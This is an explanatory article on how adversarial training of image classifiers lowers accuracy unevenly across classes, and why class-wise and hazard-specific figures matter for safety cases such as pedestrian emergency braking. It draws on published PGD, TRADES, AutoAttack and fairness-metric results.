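# Class-wise accuracy losses from adversarial training and hazard-specific safety claims

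## Adversarial training, accuracy figures and safety claims

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a camera image, to one of several classes. Its developers may have to support both a safety claim, that the model classifies ordinary inputs well enough for its use, and a security claim, that the model resists people who alter inputs on purpose to make it err. Adversarial training supports the security claim by training the model on inputs altered as an attacker would alter them, which makes it harder to fool. This training usually also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, more for some classes than for others. A team can therefore strengthen the security claim and, without noticing, weaken the safety claim for the class that matters most.

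Engineers often make the two claims separately. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety argument for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator of pedestrian emergency braking that runs in a simulator. The argument follows SOTIF (ISO 21448), an automotive standard for dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system perceives its surroundings badly. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so the argument leaves out security. If another team later hardened SMIRK's pedestrian detector by adversarial training, the training would change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and the old test results would no longer describe the model in use.

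### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that changes to an image can be too small for a person to see. Researchers have also attacked physical objects, making a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

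*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If the model f classifies an image x correctly, then x + δ is an adversarial example when f(x + δ) differs from f(x) and the size of the perturbation δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Most work in this field measures size by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

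A security claim is hard to interpret without its perturbation budget, the maximum change an attacker is allowed to make to the input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits with increasingly large perturbations. Its accuracy held up to the budget used in training and dropped sharply soon after. A sticker on a road sign falls outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 because it changes a few pixels by much more than that.

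### How adversarial training works

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause on one input within the budget. E is the expected value of that worst loss over the data, and training adjusts θ to minimize it. The objective has no separate term for accuracy on unaltered inputs or for any particular class.

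Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step then runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels and move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute how the loss would change with each pixel value, and shift every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
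3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Repeat the shift and the pull-back a fixed number of times.
4. Keep the correct labels, compute the loss on the altered images, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

In symbols, each repetition of the attack is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) ), where Π is the pull-back, or projection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven repetitions with α = 2 and ε = 8. Seven shifts of 2 could move a pixel value by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. The attack also slows training, because each update of the weights needs seven extra gradient computations.

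Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies updating the weights on the worst-case inputs. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that its assumptions do not strictly hold for their networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. Their CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of test images under a 20-step PGD attack.

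*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable weight between natural error (mistakes on unaltered inputs) and robust error. The method uses the fact that robust error equals natural error plus boundary error, the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The TRADES loss has one term for getting unaltered inputs right and another that penalises the model when its output changes under perturbation. Two models trained with TRADES can therefore balance accuracy and robustness quite differently, depending on the weight their developers chose.

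Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a tool for evaluating robustness, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks that need no tuning: two improved forms of PGD and two attacks of other kinds, one of which queries the model without using its gradients. They tested more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, with a drop of more than 10 points for 13 models. A robust accuracy figure is an upper estimate, since a stronger attack may lower it. Researchers still treat AutoAttack as the main standard for evaluation, for example in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

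### Reading accuracy from a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts how often a model gives each label to examples of each true class. The invented matrix below is for a braking system's image classifier, which was tested on 100 unaltered camera images of each class.

| True class | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled cyclist | Labelled clear road | Class-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 90 | 8 | 2 | 90% |
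| Cyclist | 6 | 92 | 2 | 92% |
| Clear road | 1 | 1 | 98 | 98% |

Clean accuracy is the share of all unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly, here 90 + 92 + 98 out of 300, or 93.3%. Class-wise accuracy, also called recall, is the same calculation within one row. To measure robust accuracy, the tester attacks the 300 images under a stated budget and fills in a new matrix, which also gives class-wise values. If the attack is as strong as the budget permits, overall robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unaltered.

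A different model could have the same cyclist and clear-road rows but a pedestrian row of 90, 2, 8. Its clean accuracy would still be 93.3% and its pedestrian accuracy 90%. If the car brakes for cyclists as well as pedestrians, it would fail to brake for eight pedestrians in a hundred with this model, compared with two in a hundred with the model in the table. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist does almost no harm here because the car still brakes, but mistaking one for clear road may be fatal. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with speed signs: reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

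### Hazards, safety cases and two kinds of claim

Safety engineers start from the harm and work back to the model. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car that does not brake for a person in front of it. A wrong label is not itself a hazard, and whether it contributes to one depends on the rest of the system, which may include a driver who brakes in time or a clinician who rechecks the scan.

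The same model can contribute to several hazards. Borg and colleagues identified two for SMIRK. In "missed pedestrian", the system fails to brake. The severity is very high, but the driver can still brake. In "ghost braking", the system brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated this hazard as a little less severe, but gave the driver a very low chance of correcting it. Because the two hazards come from opposite errors, a change that makes the model report pedestrians more readily reduces missed pedestrians but increases ghost braking.

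In medicine, too, some errors are more dangerous than others. A classifier might sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Labelling a malignant lesion benign can leave a cancer untreated, whereas labelling a benign lesion malignant leads to an unnecessary biopsy. With only two classes, a malignant lesion can only be mislabelled as benign, so class-wise accuracy on malignant lesions determines the rate of the dangerous error. This does not hold with three or more classes, as the braking example showed.

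A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It includes claims about the model, which are of two easily confused kinds. An aggregate claim gives one average over all classes, such as "the model labels at least 93% of test images correctly". A hazard-specific claim limits the errors that contribute to one named hazard under stated conditions, such as "the model labels at most 3% of pedestrians as clear road, in daylight, within 50 metres". If the invented test images were all taken under those conditions, both braking models would meet the aggregate claim, but only the model in the table would meet the hazard-specific one.

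Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single performance measure and ask for requirements tied to the outputs that a safety assessment has found to matter. The SMIRK requirements follow that advice. Borg and colleagues set a target of 93% accuracy in identifying pedestrians within 80 metres, a ceiling of 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 metres, and a separate limit on false alarms.

Safety and security teams can misread each other's documents because they use the word "robustness" differently. Hawkins and colleagues use it for a model's performance on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data, for instance because a road has flooded or a sensor has failed. In the adversarial training literature, robust accuracy is accuracy under a deliberate attack with a fixed budget, so evidence of one kind of robustness is not necessarily evidence of the other.

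### The fall in average clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and by more than papers on robust models tend to convey, since they rarely report the accuracy of a comparable model with standard training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with standard models of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the mean loss was 7.6 percentage points at a budget of 8/255 and 3.5 points with a mild budget measured by a different norm. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Only two comparisons favoured the robust model, each by about 0.4 points.

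These figures are approximate because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published sources and did not retrain the models. About half the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable because all 30 models have an exact match. The newest models in the set date from 2024.

Amerehi and Healy took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on PGD examples. Its clean accuracy fell from 79.1% to 67.8%, while its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 5.9% to 29.7%.

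Some of the loss may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the training attack only for images that were already very near the decision boundary. Clean accuracy improved, and robustness hardly changed. But for some data, clean accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, points lie along a line, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on unaltered points, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that labels every point positive is right half the time, and no attack can change its output, so it is the better model by the min-max standard.

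Zhang and colleagues used the example to show a trade-off between averages, but it also shows a class-wise loss. The classifier that always answers "positive" is right about every positive point and wrong about every negative one, so the whole fall in accuracy from 100% to 50% comes from the negative class. Mądry and colleagues found something similar in practice. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted one fixed class for every input, although standard training on the same data gave accurate models.

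Larger networks do not collapse like that, and they lose far less accuracy on average. But for a safety claim, the average loss matters less than which classes lose accuracy. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical traffic-sign recogniser that performs well overall but is very inaccurate on a few specific signs. Whether a car can safely rely on it depends on which signs those are.

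## How an average hides what happens to one class

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of class-wise accuracies, and each class's weight is its share of the test set. If class k supplies a share sₖ of the test images and the model labels a fraction aₖ of them correctly, then for K classes

overall accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_K a_K

The identity is exact because every image has one true class, and it also holds for robust accuracy. *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018) derives it for two classes and shows how overall accuracy can mislead. If 75% of the examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class is 75% accurate.

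Suppose pedestrians make up 2% of a test set, and adversarial training cuts pedestrian accuracy from 95% to 45%. If accuracy on every other class stays at 95%, overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 50, or one percentage point, to 94%. A gain of just over one point in the other classes would cancel that drop. Even without such a gain, a one-point loss is far smaller than the average loss Bunzel found for robust CIFAR-10 models, so a team would probably be pleased with it.

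The identity also shows how low one class's accuracy can be at a given overall accuracy, since all of a model's errors could fall in that class. A model with 93% overall accuracy misclassifies 7% of the test set. A class that makes up 10% of the test set could then have an accuracy as low as 30%, and a class that makes up 7% or less could have an accuracy of zero.

Balanced accuracy, the plain mean of the class-wise accuracies, removes the effect of class size. In a worked example in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), overall accuracy is 0.689 but balanced accuracy is only 0.615, because the larger classes do better. Balanced accuracy still dilutes a loss in one class. The pedestrian loss would lower it by 5 points with ten classes and by 0.05 points with 1,000. Balanced and overall accuracy are also equal when all classes are the same size, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) points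 out, and the classes in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets are. *A Skew-Sensitive Evaluation Framework for Imbalanced Data Classification* (2020) proposes weighting each class by its importance. If pedestrians had a weight of one half, the weighted accuracy would fall by 25 points. But somebody has to choose the weights, and gains in other classes could still offset part of the loss.

### Measures of disparity

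Measuring how unequal the classes are requires choosing between clean and robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues set a separate goal for each: "equalized accuracy" means a similar clean error in every class, and "equalized robustness" means a similar robust error in every class. The common measures below work for either. The values are for an invented model with four classes, whose accuracies are 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%.

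| Measure | How to compute it | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best class minus worst class | 50 points | All classes in between, and the overall level |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of a class from the mean | 18.7 points | The overall level |
| Normalised standard deviation (NSD) | Standard deviation divided by the mean | 0.27 | Whether a better value comes from weak classes or strong ones |
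| Gini coefficient | Average gap over all pairs of classes, divided by twice the mean | 0.14 | The overall level: halving every class changes nothing |
| Worst-class accuracy | Lowest class-wise accuracy | 40% | All other classes |

None of these numbers shows which class performs badly. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) plot each class's deviation from the average, in separate charts for accuracy and robustness. They warn that an average can give a false sense of robustness, because an attacker can target the most vulnerable class, which in driving might be "human".

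The range is easy to read, but it depends on the number of classes. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured the range of robust accuracy across classes on six datasets after adversarial training. The range was 40 to 50 points on four of them, including CIFAR-10, and up to 80 points on ImageNet. Even on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 6 points, although overall robust accuracy was above 95%. They plotted only 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, so the range over all 1,000 must be at least as wide.

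Recent work mostly reports worst-class accuracy, often alongside the NSD. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives both for a dozen training methods. The table shows five of its CIFAR-10 results, all for a ResNet-18. The robust figures are for AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. BAT and WAT are variants of adversarial training designed to make accuracy more equal across classes.

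| Training method | Clean, mean | Clean, worst class | Robust, mean | Robust, worst class | Robust NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 86.3% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.0% | 63.9% | 46.4% | 16.8% | 0.385 |
| TRADES | 81.5% | 67.6% | 48.2% | 25.9% | 0.350 |
| BAT | 86.7% | 72.3% | 48.2% | 20.7% | 0.341 |
| WAT | 81.1% | 69.4% | 46.0% | 29.5% | 0.276 |

PGD adversarial training and WAT look equivalent if compared only on mean robust accuracy, where they differ by half a point, but they differ by almost 13 points in the worst class.

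TRADES and BAT have the same mean robust accuracy. BAT has a slightly better NSD, but its worst-class accuracy is 5 points lower. This can happen because the NSD covers all ten classes, so closer agreement among nine of them can outweigh a bigger shortfall in the tenth.

BAT also shows why accuracy disparity and robustness disparity need separate figures. Of the 11 adversarially trained models that Zhao and colleagues compared on this network, BAT has the highest worst-class accuracy on unaltered images but the second-lowest worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack. A security team would consider it a poor choice, even though it would look good to a safety team.

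Worst-class robust accuracy also has weaknesses. It depends on the attack used. In *FERD*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate a larger robust one and improved on the worst-class accuracy of earlier methods by 15.1 points under a simple one-step attack, but by only 2.7 points under 20-step PGD and 6.4 under AutoAttack. The measure is also unreliable when each class has few test images. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 per class, Zhao and colleagues therefore report the average of the lowest tenth of classes. That figure is steadier, but it can still hide the worst classes, since ten classes with a mean of 2.3% could include several at zero.

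Some measures track change instead of level. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "fairness elasticity coefficient", e^(ΔW − ΔM), where ΔW and ΔM are the changes in worst-class and mean robust accuracy from a baseline model. A value above 1 is supposed to be good. But the coefficient can exceed 1 even when worst-class robust accuracy falls, for example by 1 point while the mean falls by 5.

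### Perfect equality at zero

The standard-trained model in the table fails on every attacked image. Xu and colleagues got the same result with a PGD attack at 8/255, where their standard-trained CIFAR-10 model had a robust error of 100% in all ten classes. Both models meet the goal of equalized robustness without protecting any class from attack.

A model with 0% accuracy on every class has a range and standard deviation of zero, the best possible value for both. The NSD and the Gini coefficient are undefined because they divide by the mean, which is also zero, so Zhao and colleagues print a dash for them. Of these measures, only worst-class accuracy, at 0%, shows the failure.

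If the attack leaves one class at 1% accuracy and the other nine at zero, the model is in practice as defenceless as before. Its range is 1 point, which still looks almost perfectly equal, but its Gini coefficient is 0.9, the highest possible with ten classes, and its NSD is 3.

A milder form of this problem affects models that have some robustness. If the invented model's four classes went from 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% to 40% each, every measure of spread would drop to zero even though no class had improved. Xu and colleagues guard against this in their method by minimising overall robust error while limiting how far any class's error may exceed the average.

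### GF-Score: splitting a robustness score by class

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, applied several of these measures to 22 public models, 17 trained on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. They did not use robust accuracy. They started from the GREAT Score, which Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, designed as a way to rate a model's robustness without attacking it. For an image x, the score is

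g(x) = √(π/2) · max(p_correct − p_rival, 0)

where p_correct is the model's confidence in the correct class and p_rival its highest confidence in any other. If the model gives a cat photograph 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the margin is 0.4 and the score is about 0.50. A mislabelled image scores zero, and the maximum is about 1.25. The GREAT Score is the average of g over many images from an image generator. Li, Chen and Ho present it as a certified lower bound on the average size of the smallest perturbation that would change the model's answer. Size here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Since the method needs only the model's ordinary outputs, it can be up to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack.

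Shah and colleagues grouped the images by true class and averaged g within each class. The average of these class scores, weighted by each class's share of the images, equals the aggregate score, as it does for accuracy. They then summarised the class scores using the range, the Gini coefficient, the worst-class score, and a penalised score equal to the mean minus half the range.

"Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" was the strongest in ten, "horse" in five and "truck" in two. Two of the ImageNet models scored 0.000 on their worst class, although their aggregate scores were 0.360 and 0.280. A team that saw only the aggregate would have no reason to suspect that the model scored zero on any class.

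These class scores guarantee less than the word "certified" implies. The formula uses only the model's outputs on unaltered images, so a model that is confidently right on those images gets a high score even if an attacker could easily fool it. The proof by Li, Chen and Ho concerns the average margin over many generated images when the same perturbation is added to all of them. It does not show that each image is safe up to its own score, but Shah and colleagues assume this when they extend the guarantee to single classes. Their CIFAR-10 aggregates are also within about 0.01 of the scores that Li, Chen and Ho obtained on real test photographs. This suggests that Shah and colleagues scored real images, although the theorem is about generated ones.

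Some evidence suggests that GREAT Score tracks robustness in practice. Li, Chen and Ho checked 20 images on one model, and each score was below the perturbation that a strong attack needed. They also tested a commercial-style task, classifying gender from faces with the DeepFace system. For faces with glasses, the score was 0.763 and accuracy under a real attack was 65.8%. For faces without glasses, the score was 0.969 and accuracy was 89.0%. But their comparison with RobustBench included only models with non-zero robust accuracy, so they never tested the score on a confident standard-trained model, where it is most likely to fail. The rank correlation between GREAT Score and RobustBench accuracy on CIFAR-10 also ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, depending on how the models' raw outputs were converted into confidences. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

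Shah and colleagues adjust this conversion with a scaling factor, the temperature. They choose the value at which the models' scores best match the order of their accuracies on unaltered (clean) images. This raises the scores' correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.90 to 1.00 on the five ImageNet models. They acknowledge that the method assumes more robust models also have higher clean accuracy, which may not hold across different kinds of model. The adjustment can also change the models' ranking by aggregate score, moving Rony2019 from 11th to 4th of 17.

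An ImageNet class scores zero when the model mislabels its unaltered images or gets them right with almost no margin, so a zero may reflect poor clean accuracy as much as weakness under attack, and the score cannot separate the two. Caution is also warranted because the ImageNet models come from an ℓ∞ leaderboard, although the score concerns ℓ2 perturbations, and because the estimates are rough with only 50 test images per class.

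### Are more robust models more unequal?

Shah and colleagues conclude that there is a tension between robustness and fairness. They base this on the range, which tends to rise with the aggregate score, but other measures in their full results support the opposite conclusion. Four of the CIFAR-10 models show the pattern.

| Model | Aggregate score | Range | Gini coefficient | Worst-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
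| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 |

Across all 17 models, the aggregate score has a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the range, −0.81 with the Gini coefficient and 0.93 with the worst-class score. Models with higher aggregate scores therefore tend to have a wider range, but they are more equal by the Gini coefficient and their weakest class usually does better. Ranking the models by RobustBench accuracy instead gives weaker correlations (0.60, −0.67 and 0.74) with the same signs. In the five ImageNet models, too, the range rises and the Gini coefficient falls as the aggregate score goes up.

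The range and the Gini coefficient disagree mostly because only the range depends on the scale of the scores. If every class's score tripled, the range would triple, while the Gini coefficient would stay the same. A model whose scores are all close to zero will have a small range. Shah and colleagues call Wu2020 the fairest CIFAR-10 model because it has the smallest range, but every class scores lower with Wu2020 than with Augustin_WRN_ext. Wu2020's strongest class scores 0.158, less than half the score of Augustin_WRN_ext's weakest class.

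The penalised score has the same problem. With ten classes, lowering the best class's accuracy by 0.1 reduces the mean by 0.01 and the penalty by 0.05, as long as that class remains the best. The penalised score therefore rises by 0.04, although one class has become worse and none has improved.

Whether robust models are "more unequal" thus depends on whether one cares about absolute or relative gaps. A safety engineer needs to know whether a particular class is accurate enough, which neither gap shows. Of the measures above, only worst-class accuracy sets a minimum for every class. If it reaches the required level, so does the accuracy of the class involved in the hazard. If it falls short, the engineer still has to look up that class, since low accuracy on cats is no evidence about accuracy on trucks.

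When the engineer already knows which class matters, the most direct figure is that class's own accuracy, with clean accuracy used for the safety claim and robust accuracy for the security claim. This figure still counts harmless and dangerous mistakes together, as in the braking example, and under attack most of the mistakes may be of one kind. In the models that Li, Lu and colleagues examined, attacks pushed images of one class into one wrong class much more easily than into the others.

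## Whether adversarial training creates the disparity or enlarges it

Later work credits two papers with discovering the disparity, but they differ on whether adversarial training creates it or enlarges it. Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes negligible under standard training. Benz and colleagues found clear differences in standard models and concluded that adversarial training widens them. The distinction matters to a team that finds a weak class in a hardened model, because class-wise tests of the original model would have revealed the weakness only if it was already there.

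### The two original experiments

Xu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in two ways, with standard training and with PGD adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. They measured each class's clean error and its robust error under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget. Every class in CIFAR-10 has the same number of images, so a shortage of training data cannot explain a weak class. The table gives their results, with the rise in clean error shown as both a difference and a factor.

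| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, adversarial | Rise in points | Factor | Robust error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 3.1 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 2.7 | 66.4% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 16.9 | 3.6 | 68.4% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 14.7 | 3.4 | 74.7% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 4.6 | 1.9 | 47.0% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 51.5% |
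| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 5.2 | 2.2 | 42.3% |
| Airplane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 7.7 | 2.9 | 44.9% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 3.4 | 34.3% |
| Mean | 5.8% | 16.2% | 10.4 | 2.8 | 55.3% |

These values come from the paper's table of class errors. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for cat, 32.8% clean error and 82.4% robust error.

Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least protection. Adversarial training cut robust error from 100% to 34.3% for cars, but only to 82.7% for cats. Xu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training tends to make hard classes harder. They saw similar patterns with a wider network, with an ℓ2 budget, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The pattern also appeared with randomised smoothing, a different defence in which the model classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most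 common label.

Benz and colleagues wrote down their protocol before running the main experiments, which makes it harder to select only the results that fit. Most of their tests concerned standard training. They compared several architectures on each of six datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, by looking at how each class's accuracy deviated from the model's average. They compared these patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape and near 0 when they are unrelated.

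The patterns were very similar across architectures, with pairwise similarities above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on ImageNet. The lowest reported value was 0.64, for two small networks on the MNIST digits. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made almost no difference, with similarities above 0.97. Benz and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to the data rather than to the network or how it was optimised.

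Cosine similarity ignores the size of the deviations, so whether a gap has grown has to be judged from the deviations themselves. With a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the weakest class was about 9 points below average after standard training and about 30 points below after adversarial training, while overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 78.9%. On ImageNet, a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had similar patterns of deviation, but the deviations were larger in the adversarially trained model.

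### How much of the gap was there before

The disagreement is largely about what counts as negligible. In Xu and colleagues' standard model, clean error is 9.5 points higher for cats than for cars, and the model makes more than six times as many mistakes on cats. After adversarial training, the gap is 28.7 points and the model makes 5.7 times as many mistakes on cats. The 9.5-point gap is small only compared with the 28.7-point gap. An engineer who needed to keep errors on cats below 10% would already have had to reject the standard model.

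Other pairs of classes fit Xu and colleagues' account better. Deer and horses had nearly the same clean error under standard training, 6.1% and 5.2%. Adversarial training raised these to 20.8% and 9.8%, widening the gap from 0.9 points to 11. In the wider network, the errors rose similarly, from 6.2% and 4.6% to 17.4% and 9.4%. Adversarial training therefore created most of the gap between deer and horses, whereas it enlarged an existing gap between cats and cars.

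The same thing happened on SVHN. The digits 3 and 8 had the highest clean errors under standard training and lost the most accuracy under adversarial training, as the idea of "hard classes" predicts. But the error on the digit 6 rose from a low 3.6% to 13.3%, the third-largest increase of the ten digits. Class-wise results from a standard model therefore give only a partial warning. A team using them would have seen reason to check cats and the digit 8, but little reason to worry about deer or the digit 6.

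### Later measurements

Zhao and colleagues report that PGD adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered average clean accuracy by 10.5 points and worst-class accuracy by 22.4 points. They do not name the worst class, which may differ between the standard and adversarially trained models. But the class with the lowest accuracy after adversarial training was at least as accurate under standard training as the standard model's worst class, so it lost at least 22.4 points, more than twice the average loss.

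On CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell from 75.17% to 57.18%, and the mean for the worst tenth of classes fell from 53.80% to 29.30%. With MobileNet-v2, a compact network, average accuracy fell by about the same amount, but the worst tenth dropped further, from 53.90% to 22.90%. These adversarial models may be less unequal than typical ones, because Zhao and colleagues kept the version of each method with the best combination of average and worst-class robust accuracy. They note that worst-class robust accuracy fluctuates a good deal during training.

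*Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, an undated Brown University report by Ahn, has a more extreme case. When Ahn trained a ResNet-9, a small network, on CIFAR-100, PGD adversarial training at 8/255 reduced average clean accuracy from 69.4% to 49.6%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 87% for the best class and from 39% to 1% for the worst. Each class has 100 test images, so the adversarially trained model classified only one image from its worst class correctly.

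On ImageNet, by contrast, the standard model's accuracy was already very unequal across classes, and adversarial training added fairly little to the disparity. Amerehi and Healy's adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 11.3 points of clean accuracy, but the standard deviation of accuracy across classes rose only from 15.65 to 17.78 points. Sampling error explains little of either standard deviation, because with 50 test images per class it would produce a spread of only about 5 or 6 points on its own.

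Faulty labels explain somewhat more of the disparity in the standard model. Amerehi and Healy repeated the test with ImageNet-ReaL, a rechecked set of labels that allows an image to have several correct answers. The standard deviation was 12.78 points for the standard model and 15.24 for the adversarial one. Adversarial training therefore increased it by 2.5 points, slightly more than the 2.1 points with the original labels.

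It is hard to tell why ImageNet differs, because the experiment differs from the CIFAR ones in two ways. ImageNet has far more classes, and Amerehi and Healy trained their pretrained network adversarially for only ten epochs (passes through the data), whereas Xu and colleagues trained theirs for 200. Brief adversarial training may leave more of the original pattern in place. Shah and colleagues scored five ImageNet models in 2026, but their comparison has no standard-trained baseline, so it can't be used to resolve the question.

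### Points or ratios

The claim that hard classes lose most holds well when the loss is measured in percentage points, but less well when it is measured as a ratio. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes in Xu and colleagues' table, a class's clean error under standard training has a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the later rise in that error in percentage points, but only about 0.33 with the factor by which it grew. Errors on cars grew 3.4-fold and errors on cats 3.1-fold. Errors on dogs, the second-hardest class, grew 2.7-fold, slightly less than the average.

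The factor for cars is imprecise because the standard model misclassified only 18 of 1,000 car images. Two more mistakes would have made the factor for cars lower than the one for cats. The general result does not depend on cars, because birds and deer, both in the upper middle of the table, also had larger factors than cats or dogs.

Percentage points are the better measure for estimating harm because they give the number of additional failures per hundred images. Ratios matter when a safety claim sets a limit close to a class's error rate under standard training. Borg and colleagues, for example, set a 7% limit on the share of pedestrians SMIRK could miss. Eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes would meet that limit after standard training, but only cars and ships would after adversarial training. Trucks were among the least affected classes, losing 5.2 points, about half the average, but their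 error rose from 4.3% to 9.5%, which is over the limit.

### Is the gap only a result of lower average accuracy?

Xu and colleagues raise the objection that the wider gap they found between classes might result from any loss of accuracy. Adversarial training lowers average accuracy, and a model that makes more mistakes has more room for its classes to differ.

One test is to compare the observed standard deviation across classes with the one that would result if adversarial training multiplied every class's clean error by the same factor. In that case, the mean error and the standard deviation would both grow by that factor. The last column of the table shows this hypothetical standard deviation. The standard deviations for Xu and colleagues are calculated from their class errors, and those for Zhao and colleagues from the means and NSDs they report.

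| Experiment | Mean clean error, standard → adversarial | Standard deviation, standard → adversarial | Standard deviation if all errors grew equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.8% → 16.2% | 2.8 → 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, wider network | 5.5% → 14.2% | 2.4 → 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.4% → 16.0% | 3.3 → 9.9 | 9.7 |
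| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | 6.7% → 17.7% | 3.4 → 10.8 | 8.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.8% → 42.8% | 11.7 → 16.7 | 20.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-100, MobileNet-v2 | 25.1% → 43.3% | 11.2 → 19.2 | 19.3 |
| Ahn, CIFAR-100, ResNet-9 | 30.6% → 50.4% | 12.7 → 21.6 | 20.9 |
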